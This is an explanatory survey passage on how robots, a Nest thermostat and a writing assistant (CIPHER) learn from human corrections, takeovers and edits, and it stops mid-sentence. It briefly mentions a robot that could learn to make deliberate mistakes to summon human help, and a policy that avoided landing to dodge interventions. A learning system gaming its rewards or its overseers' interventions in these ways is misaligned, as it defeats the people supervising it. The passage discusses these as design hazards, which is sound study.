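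### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

More traces don't help if they all contain the same ambiguity, as with the laptop and the cup beside it. In that test, Ngui and colleagues used FERRET, which extends FERL so that people can also make traces by moving objects while the arm repeats the same motion. People can use these traces to express wishes that no arm movement can show, such as keeping a cup on the table away from the laptop.

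FERRET comes in two designs. The *relational model* describes each object by its position relative to the gripper, its type, and attributes such as open, fragile or hot. It scores each object separately and then combines the scores. Moving the laptop ten centimeters left changes their relative position in the same way as moving the gripper ten centimeters right, so the model can learn from both kinds of trace. The *graph models*, which come in two versions, receive the layout of the scene and have to learn which relations matter, including those between two objects.

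Ngui and colleagues compared these three models with the original FERL network, using five random seeds for each number of traces:

| Test | FERL | Relational model | Graph models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop alone, moving the arm | Learned the feature | Learned the feature | Learned the feature, but one version needed more traces |
| Laptop alone, moving the laptop | Found only small areas above the laptop | Learned the feature | Avoided too wide an area |
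| Laptop beside a cup, moving the laptop | Did not link the feature to the laptop | Came close to the right area | Avoided too wide an area |
| Avoid the laptop only with an open cup | Learned the same avoidance for both cups | Had more error for the closed cup than the graph models | Came close to zero error for the closed cup |

In the last test, the researchers moved the arm. For the "no preference" traces with the closed cup, training encourages the network to give every position on a trace the same value, so the arm has no position to move toward or away from.

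The graph models over-generalized, learning areas so wide that an arm using them would detour around empty table. Ngui and colleagues suggest that this happens because the network can draw on the geometry of any object. A large object such as the table can then substitute for absolute position. One of the two graph models limits the influence of large and distant objects to reduce this risk, but its area was still too wide. No model did well on every test. The relational model was best at learning where the preference applied, and the graph models were best at learning under what condition it applied.

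The attributes also bring back the original problem, because Ngui and colleagues entered them by hand. If someone cares whether a cup is full and the list has no entry for that, the model will treat a "no preference" trace with an empty cup as a contradiction. The researchers propose replacing the list with descriptions that a model learns from data.

The researchers made all the traces themselves and ran no user study, so the five seeds show how much the results vary between runs but not how much people differ. Only the laptop moved in the tests, but a user who wants the arm to stop passing over the laptop might clear both the laptop and the cup off the table, and the robot would again be unable to tell which of them mattered.

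## Human takeovers of robots: training data or help on the spot

In a *takeover*, a person takes control of a robot during a task, as when a safety driver grabs the wheel or an operator steers a gripper back to the shirt it dropped. A push on a robot arm lets the robot adjust its reward weights, but the robot still has to work out the movement itself. In a takeover, the person performs the movement, often for several seconds, so the robot can copy it. Copying makes sense only if the person would do the same thing the next time the robot's sensors register the same situation.

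Some designers store takeovers and use them to retrain the robot's *policy*, the function that turns what the robot senses into its next action. Retraining changes every later run. Others add the person's input to the current run without storing it.

### Copying the person at the wheel

The simplest way to train a policy is *behavioral cloning*, in which the robot learns to reproduce an expert's recorded actions. But a small error can take the robot somewhere the expert never went, where it has no examples to follow and makes larger errors. An older algorithm, DAgger, lets the learner influence where the robot goes while the expert supplies the right action for each state it reaches. In one version, the robot carries out either the expert's action or the learner's at every instant, chosen at random with weighted odds. A person steering a car that responds only some of the time feels a lag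 and may start to overcorrect, which spoils the training examples.

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, therefore let the person decide when to switch. HG stands for "human-gated", and the method works as follows:

1. Train a first policy by behavioral cloning.
2. Let the policy drive while the expert watches.
3. When the expert thinks the car has entered an unsafe state, they take over, steer it back to safety and return control.
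4. For every moment of the takeover, store what the policy could sense together with what the expert did.
5. Add these examples to all the earlier ones, retrain the policy and return to step 2.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. Each method started from 10,000 expert actions and added about 2,000 in each of five rounds. In the final test, the car trained by behavioral cloning left the road six times and had one collision. The DAgger car left the road once and had one collision, and the HG-DAgger car did neither. The test covered only five obstacle layouts, so the researchers treat the result as a reason for further trials.

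### Learning when nobody steps in

HG-DAgger throws away all the driving that the expert was content to leave alone. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, proposed using that part as well, and extended the work in *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021). Their method, EIL, gives every action a cost and always chooses the cheapest. It sorts the recorded driving into three groups, each of which constrains the costs:

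| Part of the run | Label | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Robot driving, well before a takeover | Good enough | Cost at or below a threshold |
| Robot driving, just before a takeover | Bad | Cost above the threshold |
| Person driving | Takeover | The person's action costs less than any alternative |

Training penalizes each violation in proportion to its size. With only the last constraint, EIL would be equivalent to HG-DAgger. Spencer and colleagues prove that a robot trained this way may copy the expert's recoveries perfectly and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding situations that require them.

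The comparison used a one-tenth-scale car, a human supervisor and a sharp right turn. With HG-DAgger, the car stopped colliding after 223 expert examples, compared with 311 for EIL. But after 24 rounds, its steering was much jerkier, at 0.0217 on the team's measure, compared with 0.0135 for EIL and 0.0114 for the human. Most of the HG-DAgger examples were abrupt recoveries, so the car learned to weave even when it didn't need to recover.

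EIL treats the absence of a takeover as approval. This is risky because people may withhold corrections from an incompetent robot, as the study of 60 supervisors found. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) also learns from moments without a takeover, but it uses an explicit model of how people decide to step in.

### Corrections that always count as good

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence uses takeovers to train a large model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In the company's method, RECAP, the robot attempts a task hundreds of times and an operator steps in on some attempts. A second neural network learns to estimate how many steps remain until the task is done. RECAP uses these estimates to label each action "Advantage: positive" if it did sufficiently better than expected, and "Advantage: negative"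 otherwise. The model trains on actions with both labels and then controls the robot with the label set to positive.

The researchers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's own data counts as positive, but RECAP labels every human correction positive, whatever the second network estimates. It gives corrections no other special weight. Amin and colleagues call this labeling reasonable "if we assume that human experts always provide good corrective actions". They also acknowledge that taking over is disruptive, that even experts vary in quality, and that corrections can't improve subtle things such as overall speed. They use takeovers mainly to fix large mistakes.

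For making espresso, the team collected 429 attempts with corrections and 414 without. Training on them more than doubled the number of successful drinks per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Folding varied laundry improved by similar amounts. But successes per hour also rose 50% for folding T-shirts and shorts, and that training used no takeovers. The team didn't train the robot on any one task both with and without corrections, so the contribution of the corrections is unknown.

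In another test that might have helped settle this, the robot learned to stop folding a shirt with its collar facing down and reached 97% success. The main text presents this as learning without corrections, but an appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same test.

### Help that ends with the run

*Corrective Shared Autonomy for Addressing Task Variability* (Hagenow, Senft and colleagues, 2021) is about jobs where the robot's plan is mostly right but the material varies. Screws differ slightly, pieces of wood have different properties, and air bubbles form under a sheet of composite. A designer may know that problems are likely when a drill touches the surface, but not how far out of line a particular part will be. If the robot kept a 3-millimeter correction made for one part, it could misplace the rivet in the next.

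Their robot therefore adds the person's input to its plan:

commanded state = planned state + correction

The person moves a small three-axis device similar to a joystick. While the robot moves through the air, the three axes shift its position. Once it touches a surface, two of them shift the tool along the surface and the third changes how hard it presses. Pushing against the direction of travel slows the robot or makes it back up to redo a missed spot. When the person lets the device return to center, the correction fades to zero.

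Six people did three tasks modeled on aircraft manufacturing. They worked by hand, by steering the robot's position throughout, and by correcting a robot that otherwise worked alone. The table gives the average seconds of human input, followed by the total time:

| Task | By hand | Steering throughout | Correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting rivets | 7.9 / 8.5 | 34.9 / 64.0 | 9.8 / 44.3 |
| Polishing | 7.7 / 7.7 | 21.5 / 24.1 | 6.3 / 12.3 |
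| Laying a sheet | 45.9 / 47.2 | 46.5 / 82.7 | 14.7 / 118.6 |

Correcting took much less human input than steering, and participants tended to rate it as less physically demanding. But laying the sheet took the most total time with corrections, partly because the researchers had slowed the robot to give people time to spot problems. The paper's text describes total time as lower than with steering for all three tasks, but its figures contradict this. With six participants, Hagenow and colleagues report only descriptive statistics.

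The study does not test whether forgetting is the right choice. The experimenters put the errors in fixed places, so a robot that remembered the corrections from the practice run could have avoided those errors in the measured run. Hagenow and colleagues see learning as a possible later addition. Forgetting also has a drawback if errors repeat. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) points out that people may assume a robot they have corrected won't make the same mistake twice.

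A follow-up paper, *Informing Real-time Corrections in Corrective Shared Autonomy Through Expert Demonstrations* (2021), uses differences between expert demonstrations to find where corrections may be needed. The same idea could help decide which corrections to store. If people correct a robot the same way at the same point every time, the plan is probably wrong there. If their corrections differ, the robot should probably leave that point to the person.

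### Was the person's action right?

Training a robot to copy a takeover assumes that the person acted well. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Q-OIL* with eight people who supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. The researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task and used its estimates to score people's actions. Takeover actions scored worse than both the reference policy's actions and ordinary human demonstrations.

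The robot's final policy also chose actions that scored at least as well as the human ones in the same states. People and robots both usually succeeded, so Teegavarapu and colleagues think they had often settled on different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. A person who usually grasps from the left will "correct" a robot that was about to succeed from the right. The scores may be somewhat too low for the human actions, though, because a reference policy trained by trial and error may underrate solutions it seldom tried.

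People took over after the robot's progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps. The robot's last action before a takeover was about as good as its actions at other times, so attributing a takeover to that action alone will often be wrong.

The team's own method, Q-OIL, treats a takeover mainly as a suggestion. The robot gets a bonus for actions like the person's, so it tries them more often, but task success determines which ones it keeps. Q-OIL estimates the value of future states without the bonus, so the bonus doesn't spread to earlier actions. If it did, the robot would learn to make the mistakes that bring a person in to help. A two-armed robot using Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a bag in 50% of 30 trials, while a method that combined copying with trial and error never did. The robot also poured coffee beans in 70% of ten trials with Q-OIL, compared with 30%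 for the other method.

### Right then, wrong later

Even a good takeover can be bad training data if the robot repeats the movements in another situation. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, found that robots trained on takeovers made after an error performed recovery movements when nothing was wrong. They gave the operator a headset that showed the robot's planned path, so the operator could step in before the error. Robots trained on these earlier takeovers made about a tenth as many unnecessary recoveries, counting only successful attempts.

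Earlier takeovers did not reliably make robots more successful when the robots simply copied them. Success fell from 48% to 40% at folding a towel but rose from 20% to 36% at putting a lemon in a drawer. A robot needs to recognize when to recover as well as know how, and copying worked best with a mixture of early and late takeovers, which gave 52% success with the towel and 60% with the lemon.

Jiang and colleagues did better with PHIL, a method that trains the robot to prefer the person's movement to the one it had planned from the same position. With early takeovers, PHIL succeeded in 70.3% of trials on average, against 44.0% for HG-DAgger with late ones. On the mixture, however, PHIL's success rates were between 0% and 20%.

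A takeover can also last too long. *AutoIntervene* (2026) points out that an operator who is slow to hand back control records actions in states the robot already handles. Its system returns control automatically once the robot is back in familiar states, and policies trained with it succeeded more often on average than those trained with manual switching.

### Puddles, nerves and slow reactions

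In Kelly and colleagues' notation, the expert reacts to the full state of the world, but HG-DAgger stores the expert's action with the robot's narrower observation. The training example therefore leaves out anything only the person noticed.

Suppose a delivery robot passes the same spot in a corridor 100 times. On five runs there is a puddle that its sensors can't detect, and a person takes over and steers half a meter to the left. HG-DAgger stores the five swerves and none of the 95 uneventful runs. If the original demonstrations include ten straight runs past the spot, a policy that predicts the average action will steer 5 × 0.5 / 15, or about 0.17 meters, to the left every time, which is too little to avoid the puddle and unnecessary on a dry floor.

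EIL would label the 95 uneventful runs good enough, but this only limits the penalty for driving straight. Swerving would still rank above driving straight because of the takeovers, and nothing in the uneventful runs reverses that. RECAP would use the uneventful runs as examples. If it labeled 40% of them positive, there would be 38 straight runs and five swerves, and a model that reproduced this mixture would swerve on about 12% of runs, whether or not there was a puddle. More training can't fix this, because the reason for the swerve isn't in the data. The robot needs either a better sensor or a person to help on the spot.

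A supervisor who is too cautious causes a different error. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a fixed rule stood in for the supervisor in a landing task, intervening based on vertical speed. When the rule also intervened at speeds the expert used, a policy trained with a method called RIFT landed more slowly than the expert. A policy trained with another method, RLIF, which penalizes what the robot did just before a takeover, avoided takeovers by staying away from the ground. An overly cautious human supervisor could probably make a real robot too cautious in the same way.

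The same person may choose different moments to take over when shown the same robot failure more than once. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had two operators watch 100 videos of robot failures five times each and mark when they would take over. More than half of the marked moments differed by over a third of a second, and for one operator 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. The paper's method learns the range of results an action can lead to, including takeovers, and favors actions whose worse results are still acceptable. On a simulated box-arranging task, it succeeded 94% of the time, 44 percentage points more than RLIF. But a robot that avoids actions that sometimes trigger a takeover may also defer to a supervisor who is sometimes too cautious.

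None of these experiments separated takeovers that fixed a real error in the policy from those made out of caution, out of habit or because of an unseen obstacle. Zhang and colleagues used only videos of failures, and the landing rule was based only on speed. A direct test would hide an obstacle from the robot's sensors during some training runs, then remove it and run a frozen-state test to count the unnecessary detours. It would also help to record why each person stepped in. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends this because pulling a robot back from danger and showing it how to finish a task teach different things. An operator could record the reason by pressing one button after handing back control.

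## A thermostat that learned a schedule from manual adjustments

Turning a thermostat's dial is one of the simplest corrections a person can make. It consists only of a temperature and a time, whereas someone who pushes a robot arm may also tilt the cup it is holding by accident. A thermostat can still learn the wrong thing from the adjustment, because someone who turns up the heating at nine in the evening may want a warmer house every evening, or only that night because they have a cold.

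The Nest Learning Thermostat went on sale in the United States in October 2011 for $249, when an ordinary programmable thermostat cost $30 to $40. Its maker, Nest Labs, wanted to spare people the work of programming a schedule, which many owners of programmable thermostats never did. The Nest's Auto-Schedule feature builds the schedule from the owner's adjustments. Matsuoka, Lee and colleagues (2014) explain the method in *Automated control-schedule acquisition within an intelligent controller*, a patent assigned to the company.

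### From a turn of the dial to a schedule entry

The patent describes possible versions of the method, and the product's code may differ, but the main rules match Google's current help pages for the older Nest models. The schedule is a list of *setpoints*, each a target temperature with the day and time it takes effect. In the patent's main version, turning the dial changes the temperature at once, and the change lasts until the next setpoint. Around midnight, the thermostat works out what the day's adjustments should do to the schedule.

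In the first days it learns from single adjustments, in three steps:

1. It groups setpoints that are less than 30 minutes apart and replaces each group with one. If someone chooses 76°F at 7:30 and changes it to 72°F at 7:40, the result is 72°F at 7:30.
2. It copies the new setpoints to other days. A Tuesday adjustment usually goes onto every weekday, and a Saturday adjustment onto both weekend days. If learning began on a Sunday, adjustments from the first three days go onto all seven days.
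3. It merges the result with the existing schedule and removes most setpoints that are less than an hour apart or that change the temperature by no more than one degree.

In one version in the patent, this phase lasts at least two days and continues until the user has made changes in ten separate hours. Google's *How Nest thermostats learn*, which covers the Nest Thermostat E and the first three generations of the Learning Thermostat, gives its length as about a week. The sensitive week starts again when the owner first switches to a new mode, such as from heating to cooling.

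After that, the thermostat learns only from at least two similar changes. The days on which they occur determine the scope:

| Similar changes on | Days the thermostat changes |
|---|---|
| Two weekdays in a row | Monday to Friday |
| Saturday and Sunday | Saturday and Sunday |
| A weekday and a weekend day in a row | All seven days |
| The same day two weeks in a row | That day of the week |

It makes sense for a new thermostat to change its schedule on less evidence, because it has little or no schedule to spoil and its owner has to keep adjusting it until it learns something. Later, a wrong lesson can overwrite a schedule that already works.

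The second adjustment adds much less evidence if it has the same cause as the first, as with the two shortened emails to one impatient recipient. Adjustments on consecutive evenings often share a cause, such as a guest or a heat wave. Adjustments on two successive Mondays are less likely to, but the thermostat changes only its Monday schedule in response, whereas after adjustments on consecutive evenings it changes at least two days and sometimes all seven. Suppose a guest who likes a cool house arrives on Friday, and the owner lowers the temperature that evening and again on Saturday. Because the adjustments fall on both a weekday and a weekend day, the thermostat will keep the house cool every evening after the guest has left. The same rule works well for someone whose routine has changed, since a preference that appears on both types of day probably doesn't depend on the type of day.

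Owners could make a lasting change by entering a setpoint in the schedule. According to Google's *Change the temperature to update the thermostat schedule*, learning does not alter these entries. The early product had no equally simple way to mark an adjustment as a one-off fix. If owners turned Auto-Schedule off, every adjustment ended at the next scheduled change, but the thermostat also stopped learning from adjustments they wanted it to repeat.

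Auto-Schedule also limits how wrong a learned schedule can be by using only temperatures that a person has chosen at least once. Nest Labs' white paper *Enhanced Auto-Schedule* (2014) traces this rule to trials before the launch, in which people disliked it when the thermostat saved energy by choosing a temperature they had never set. The rule doesn't help with the weekend guest, because somebody did choose that temperature.

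### What early owners reported

For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people from 19 households in eight states between February and September 2012. In ten households, one person also kept a diary for three weeks, recording comings and goings, changes to the thermostat and reactions to it. Once a week, the ten diarists uploaded screenshots of the thermostat's schedule and its heating and cooling history, which the researchers compared with the diaries.

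One man was happy with his Nest in February but by August was considering removing it. His pregnant daughter had visited and disliked hot weather, so the family turned the temperature down for her. The thermostat then treated the lower temperature as a daily preference. "I feel like I've lost control over it," he told the researchers. Under the thermostat's learning rules, the visit may have lasted long enough to produce two matching adjustments, or it may have fallen in the sensitive week after the family first switched to cooling. The study doesn't establish which.

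Another owner had the opposite complaint and called the thermostat "arrogant". They had set it to 75°F for the evening and expected it to stay there at least that night, but it changed back. An adjustment that lasts only until the next setpoint can be too short even for a one-off fix.

Several people found that the thermostat had recorded their adjustments without working out a sensible pattern. One man had played with the dial constantly in the first week because it was fun, and ended up with a schedule that was "all over the map". He erased it and started again, making no more than three adjustments a day. Later he deleted the temporary changes that the Nest had saved, and it then seemed to stop learning. He couldn't find out why and assumed it was his own fault. Another man entered his schedule by hand because he didn't want the thermostat to learn from relatives who, he believed, set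 the temperature needlessly high or low. The learning system had no information about who had turned the dial.

Yang and Newman list nine participants who said the Nest remembered their settings well enough and eight who said the learning did not work well. They call the nine more than half, which is true of these 17 people but not of all 23 participants. Many of the satisfied participants kept regular hours or consistent temperatures, so they probably made few adjustments that the thermostat could misread. People who adjusted it to suit changing situations tended to have more trouble. Still, most participants liked the Nest overall, mainly because it was easy to control from the dial or a phone. Many dissatisfied owners left the learning on and corrected the schedule themselves.

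These interviews show that the thermostat misread adjustments in ordinary homes and how people coped, but not how often it misread them. Calculating a rate requires the number of one-off adjustments people made and the number that the thermostat then repeated, and the study reports neither. Owners also can't report errors they didn't notice, such as a schedule that heats an empty house. Some of their complaints had other causes, such as a motion sensor that failed to detect people at home.

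The sample adds further uncertainty. The researchers recruited partly by contacting people who had posted publicly about their Nest, who may have had unusually good or bad experiences. Of the 19 people mainly in charge of the thermostats, 18 were men, and participants tended to be affluent and interested in technology. They may have been more willing than most to repair a bad schedule. Yang and Newman say they did not intend the study to evaluate the Nest. The diaries came closest to a count. A follow-up could ask people after each adjustment whether they meant it only for that day, then check whether the change appeared in the schedule.

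### The changes it missed

Requiring a pattern can also make the thermostat under-generalize. Nest Labs' white paper gives the example of someone who installed the thermostat in mid-December and preferred 72°F at nine in the morning. After a few weeks, they repeatedly turned it down to 69°F. The original algorithm would have missed the change, while the redesigned one, released in November 2014, moved the setpoint to 69°F.

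The redesign uses the whole history of adjustments, the room temperature and whether anyone is home. It also treats a lack of adjustments as a sign of satisfaction, which can be wrong too. One woman in Yang and Newman's study had found her previous thermostat so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt indoors, even in summer, instead of changing the setting.

Nest Labs tested the redesign for six weeks in late summer. It told all participants that they were getting a new version but gave half of them the old one. People with the new version adjusted the temperature 8% less often (30.74 times versus 33.31) and edited their schedules 31% less often (1.16 times versus 1.69). The white paper doesn't give the number of participants or any measure of uncertainty, so it is hard to know how much of the 8% is due to chance.

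Fewer adjustments suggest a better schedule, but the count doesn't show why people made them. Even with the new version, people made about five adjustments a week. Some were probably one-off changes that no schedule could have anticipated, some repeated a correction the thermostat had failed to learn from, and some reversed a change it had wrongly learned. In the survey afterwards, 46% of those with the new version preferred it to the one they had used before. Among those who had the old version throughout, 36% also said they preferred their current version, although it hadn't changed. People's general impressions are therefore a poor guide to what a thermostat has learned.

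### Flagging an exception

Yang and Newman argue that more sensors would not solve the problem, because some events are too rare to form a pattern and often only the people in the house know the reason for an adjustment. Their main proposal is *exception flagging*, in which the thermostat would still learn from adjustments, except any that a person marked as exceptions.

Yang and Newman, who didn't build or test this feature, expected it to be easy to program but hard to design well. Someone turning the dial may not yet know whether the adjustment is an exception. It may be easier to tell afterwards, but then the designer has to decide when to ask and how to get people to review old adjustments to a device they seldom think about. People also won't think to flag anything unless they know the thermostat is learning, and a guest or an uninterested relative may not know. The proposal suits homes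 where most adjustments are routine. In a home with irregular hours, people would have to flag so many exceptions that marking the adjustments they want to last might take less effort.

The closest feature in the current product is a temperature hold, which suspends scheduled changes for a chosen time. Google's *Hold the temperature on your thermostat* suggests using it to keep visitors comfortable. The fourth-generation Learning Thermostat has this feature, but older learning models do not. The cheaper Nest Thermostat also has it, though it does not learn a schedule from adjustments. A hold would have satisfied the owner who wanted 75°F all evening.

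A hold may not stop the thermostat from learning a temporary change, though. Google's instructions do not specify whether the thermostat leaves held temperatures out of its learning. If the temperature someone wants isn't listed in the app, they have to make an ordinary adjustment to that temperature before starting the hold. Except for energy-saving temperatures, a hold lasts at most 24 hours, so a week-long visit requires a new one every day.

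### Asking before changing the schedule

The fourth-generation model, released in 2024, replaced Auto-Schedule with a feature called Smart Schedule. Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)* describes three settings. On *Automatic*, the thermostat changes the schedule and notifies the owner in the app. On *Suggestions*, it proposes each change, and the owner accepts or rejects it. On *Off*, it does not change the schedule. The page doesn't specify how many repeated adjustments trigger a change, so the two-change rule may not apply to Smart Schedule. The Thermostat E and older Learning Thermostats still use Auto-Schedule (Google, *Disable learning for the temperature schedule*). *Google Home app will show estimated Nest Thermostat energy savings next month* (Schenck, 2026) lists the upgrades Google announced in November 2026, which include support for more temperature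 sensors but no change to schedule learning.

Smart Schedule also shows a message when it is learning from an adjustment. This resembles another of Yang and Newman's proposals, *incidental intelligibility*, or explaining the system in small pieces while people are using it for something else. Their third proposal, *constrained engagement*, is to ask people for occasional, thoughtful input without overwhelming them. The Suggestions setting does this by prompting the owner only when the thermostat has found a change worth making. By then, the owner may know whether the guest has left. But an owner who ignores the notifications gets no benefit from the learning.

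Google's pages don't include figures on how often people accept these suggestions. The best evidence on approval comes from a 12-week field study of a different system, ThermoCoach, described in *How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?* (Yang, Pisharoty et al., 2016). All the homes had a Nest. One group programmed it by hand, one used its automatic features, and one programmed it by hand and also received emails proposing three new schedules. Eight of the 13 homes that received proposals adopted a new schedule based on them. The group that received proposals saved 12.4% more energy than the automatic group and 4.7% more than the group that only programmed by hand. Programming by hand also saved more energy than the automatic features, so the proposals account for only part of the 12.4% difference.

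ThermoCoach based its proposals on when people were at home, and the study measured energy use, so it doesn't show whether approval prevents misread adjustments. But its emails let people edit a proposed schedule before activating it, which would help them control when a change applies. Google describes only accepting or rejecting a suggestion, so an owner who agrees with a new temperature but wants it only on weekdays would have to correct the schedule by hand.

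## Edits to a writing assistant's drafts

When a user edits a draft, the writing assistant gets a whole rewritten text, rather than the single temperature a thermostat gets from a correction. The edits may show that the user wanted bullet points and no greeting, but not whether they will want the same next time, or in which documents. Gao and colleagues (2024) concentrated on the question of which documents a preference applies to. They named their general setup PRELUDE and their learning algorithm CIPHER.

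### From an edit to a stored description

PRELUDE works in rounds. The user supplies a document or some notes, the assistant drafts a summary or an email, and the user edits the draft. The round's score is the *edit distance*, the smallest number of tokens (words or parts of words) that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the edited version. If every word were one token, changing "Best regards" to "Many thanks" would give a distance of 2. The assistant should keep the total distance across rounds as low as possible.

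One edit from the study shows how CIPHER learns. A language model had summarized a Wikipedia article about Puerto Plata, a province of the Dominican Republic, in several paragraphs. The simulated user turned them into a bulleted list with short entries for the location, the capital and the founding date. CIPHER handles such an edit as follows:

1. It gives a language model both versions and asks what they show about "this user's generic preference in terms of writing style and formatting".
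2. It stores the answer, a short phrase, with a vector, which is a list of numbers that represents the content of the article.
3. When the next document arrives, it computes a vector for that document and finds the stored vectors most similar to it. Gao and colleagues tried using the nearest one and the nearest five.
4. If it has found five, a language model condenses their five phrases into one.
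5. The assistant writes the new draft with an instruction to follow that phrase.

In round 19, CIPHER's description of the user's preference for a Wikipedia page included "a Narrative Q&A Style". The user wanted questions and answers only for movie reviews and storytelling mainly for news articles, so CIPHER probably carried these over from other documents. In round 124, the description was "Concise and factual writing style, bullet-point formatting", which was close to the user's hidden preference for bullet points, parallel structure and brevity.

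If the user changes little or nothing, CIPHER skips the first step and stores the phrase it has just used. It therefore treats an accepted draft as evidence that the phrase describes the user's preference.

The question in the first step assumes there is a general preference to find. The prompt also instructs the model to recommend only preferences "that are widely used" and includes no option to answer that the user had a reason specific to this article.

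### One preference for every document

Gao and colleagues ran each task for 200 rounds. The summary task used documents from five sources and the email task used documents from four. Each source in a task supplied the same number of documents, and the order was mixed. The simulated user's preference depended on the source. For example, it wanted news retold as a story for young children and paper abstracts turned into tweets with emojis. The assistant never saw the name of the source and had to infer the kind of document from its text.

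GPT-4 played the user. It first judged whether the draft suited the hidden preference, and rewrote it only if it did not. Without the first step, it edited even drafts that already suited the preference. GPT-4 also did all the assistant's writing and inference. OpenAI released it in 2023 and has since replaced it several times, so the results below do not show what current models can do.

| Method | Summaries: total edit cost | Emails: total edit cost |
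|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference, from the first five rounds | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One preference, updated from all past edits | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five nearest past edits shown to the model | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER, five nearest descriptions | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| Assistant told the true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

The figures are averages of three runs. The two methods that look up past documents used MPNET, a model that turns text into vectors. With an older model, BERT, CIPHER did better on emails (8,391) and worse on summaries (35,811).

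When an assistant learned a single preference from the user's first few edits and applied it to every summary, the user had to edit 35% more than when the assistant learned nothing. Without learning, the user changed about 241 tokens per summary. Suppose the single preference suited one of the five sources perfectly and reduced the edits there to 33 tokens, the average when the assistant was told the user's true preferences. That would save 208 tokens on each summary from that source, but 52 extra tokens of editing on each summary from the other four would cancel the gain. Gao and colleagues suggest that stating a preference pushes the model further toward one style than it would go by default, so the user has more to undo when the style is wrong.

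The 65,218 figure is uncertain because its standard deviation over the three runs was 17,466, slightly more than its difference from no learning. Results for the preference updated from all past edits varied much less (standard deviation 2,210), but it still led to 20% more editing than no learning. So using more edits did not fix a rule with the wrong scope.

In email, the same approach saved 21%, most likely because the hidden preferences conflicted less. A bulleted list, a children's story and a set of questions and answers have little in common, so turning one into another means rewriting nearly everything. A casual email to a colleague and a friendly one to a researcher share much of their wording. Applying a preference too widely did less harm in email, and the benefit where the preference did apply outweighed that harm.

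That saving does not mean the scope was right, because total edit distance combines improvements and harms and can fall while some kinds of email get worse. A separate total for each source or the paired situations described earlier would reveal this.

### Similar text, different scope

CIPHER uses content similarity to select which preferences to apply, on the assumption that similar documents call for similar treatment. This mostly worked in summarization. With MPNET, when five documents were retrieved for each new one, 76% of them came from the same source as the new document. Retrieval could still go wrong when documents from different sources shared a topic, as when a Wikipedia page about a film resembled a movie review.

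For email, only 25% of the retrieved documents came from the right source, the same as choosing at random among four equally common sources. Yet CIPHER reduced editing by two-thirds, and its descriptions matched the right source's preference 47% of the time. The reduction may have come largely from descriptions that suited several kinds of email, so it is weaker evidence that CIPHER finds the right scope than the reduction for summaries is.

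Newer models still have this difficulty, which also affects preferences that users state in words. Lu and colleagues gave a classifier a stored preference and a request, without the circumstances that determined whether the preference should apply. In 99.4% of the pairs of situations, it marked the preference for use in both. A note about a delayed project, for example, has the same topic whether it goes to a friend or to a manager. Three current models were shown the circumstances and 16 stored preferences, but they still chose an answer that applied the preference in 18% to 23% of the situations where it should not have been used.

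### A user who never makes an exception

Gao and colleagues assume that a hidden preference drives all the edits in a round. They acknowledge in a footnote that people may make edits inconsistent with their preferences, but their simulated user has no other reason to edit, such as shortening an email because the recipient is about to board a plane. This amounts to setting the chance of a lasting wish to 1 before the first edit in the probability calculation for shortened emails. CIPHER therefore has to decide only where to use a correction, not whether to keep it, and a system that kept every correction would do no worse for keeping them all.

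The small human evaluation of CIPHER could not test how it handles people's own exceptions, because the researchers told participants which style to prefer. They also recruited the participants from their personal network. Seven people compared 15 pairs of summaries, and in 11 pairs the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to that of the assistant that saw five past edits. Three people also edited a mixture of 20 summaries. Their changes totaled 211 tokens on average for CIPHER, compared with 98 for the assistant that knew the true preference.

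People often edit drafts for reasons that the assistant can't see. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied 30,000 medical encounters in which a deployed product drafted notes from the conversation and a clinician could edit them. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's inputs did not support. A doctor might add a laboratory result that never came up in the conversation, which is a one-off fix because the next patient will have a different result. The 45% is not a rate of one-off fixes, though, because it counts notes rather than single changes, and some unsupported changes reflect a clinician's judgment, which may well recur.

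People also edit less thoroughly than simulated users. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) ran a simplified version of PRELUDE with both groups. Each user edited summaries for one audience, such as busy managers. One method showed the model the user's last five edits, and another kept a running list of inferred preferences. With GPT-4o as the user, both methods needed only one edit to beat no learning.

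In a study of 30 people, showing the model past edits brought no significant improvement between the first summary and the tenth. Keeping a running list did bring a significant improvement (p = 0.003), but only eight people used it, and all of them seemed to be just cutting sentences. Gröner and Chiou suspect fatigue and do not count the improvement as a benefit. They also excluded 34 of the 64 people who finished the task. The study left out retrieval by context, so it is not a direct test of CIPHER.

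One of their examples shows how a correct lesson can be useless. The model inferred that "the user shortened the summary significantly", but it did not record the length of either version. Its later summaries were no shorter, which is under-generalization even though the preference was in the list.

Edit distance is a rough measure of success. In Gröner and Chiou's study, people's ratings of a draft correlated only weakly with how much they then changed it (−0.32). Edit distance also doesn't measure effort, since someone can delete three paragraphs in a second or spend ten minutes finding one wrong date. An unedited draft has an edit distance of zero whether the user loved it or ran out of patience.

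### Training a model on logged edits

CIPHER leaves the language model unchanged and stores what it learns as text. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, a group that includes two of the PRELUDE researchers, studied the alternative of training the model on edits from deployment logs. The logs may come from one person, to personalize a model, or from many, to teach it what they generally want. Each entry contains the context, the draft and the edited version, and training can use it in three ways. The Puerto Plata edit could serve as:

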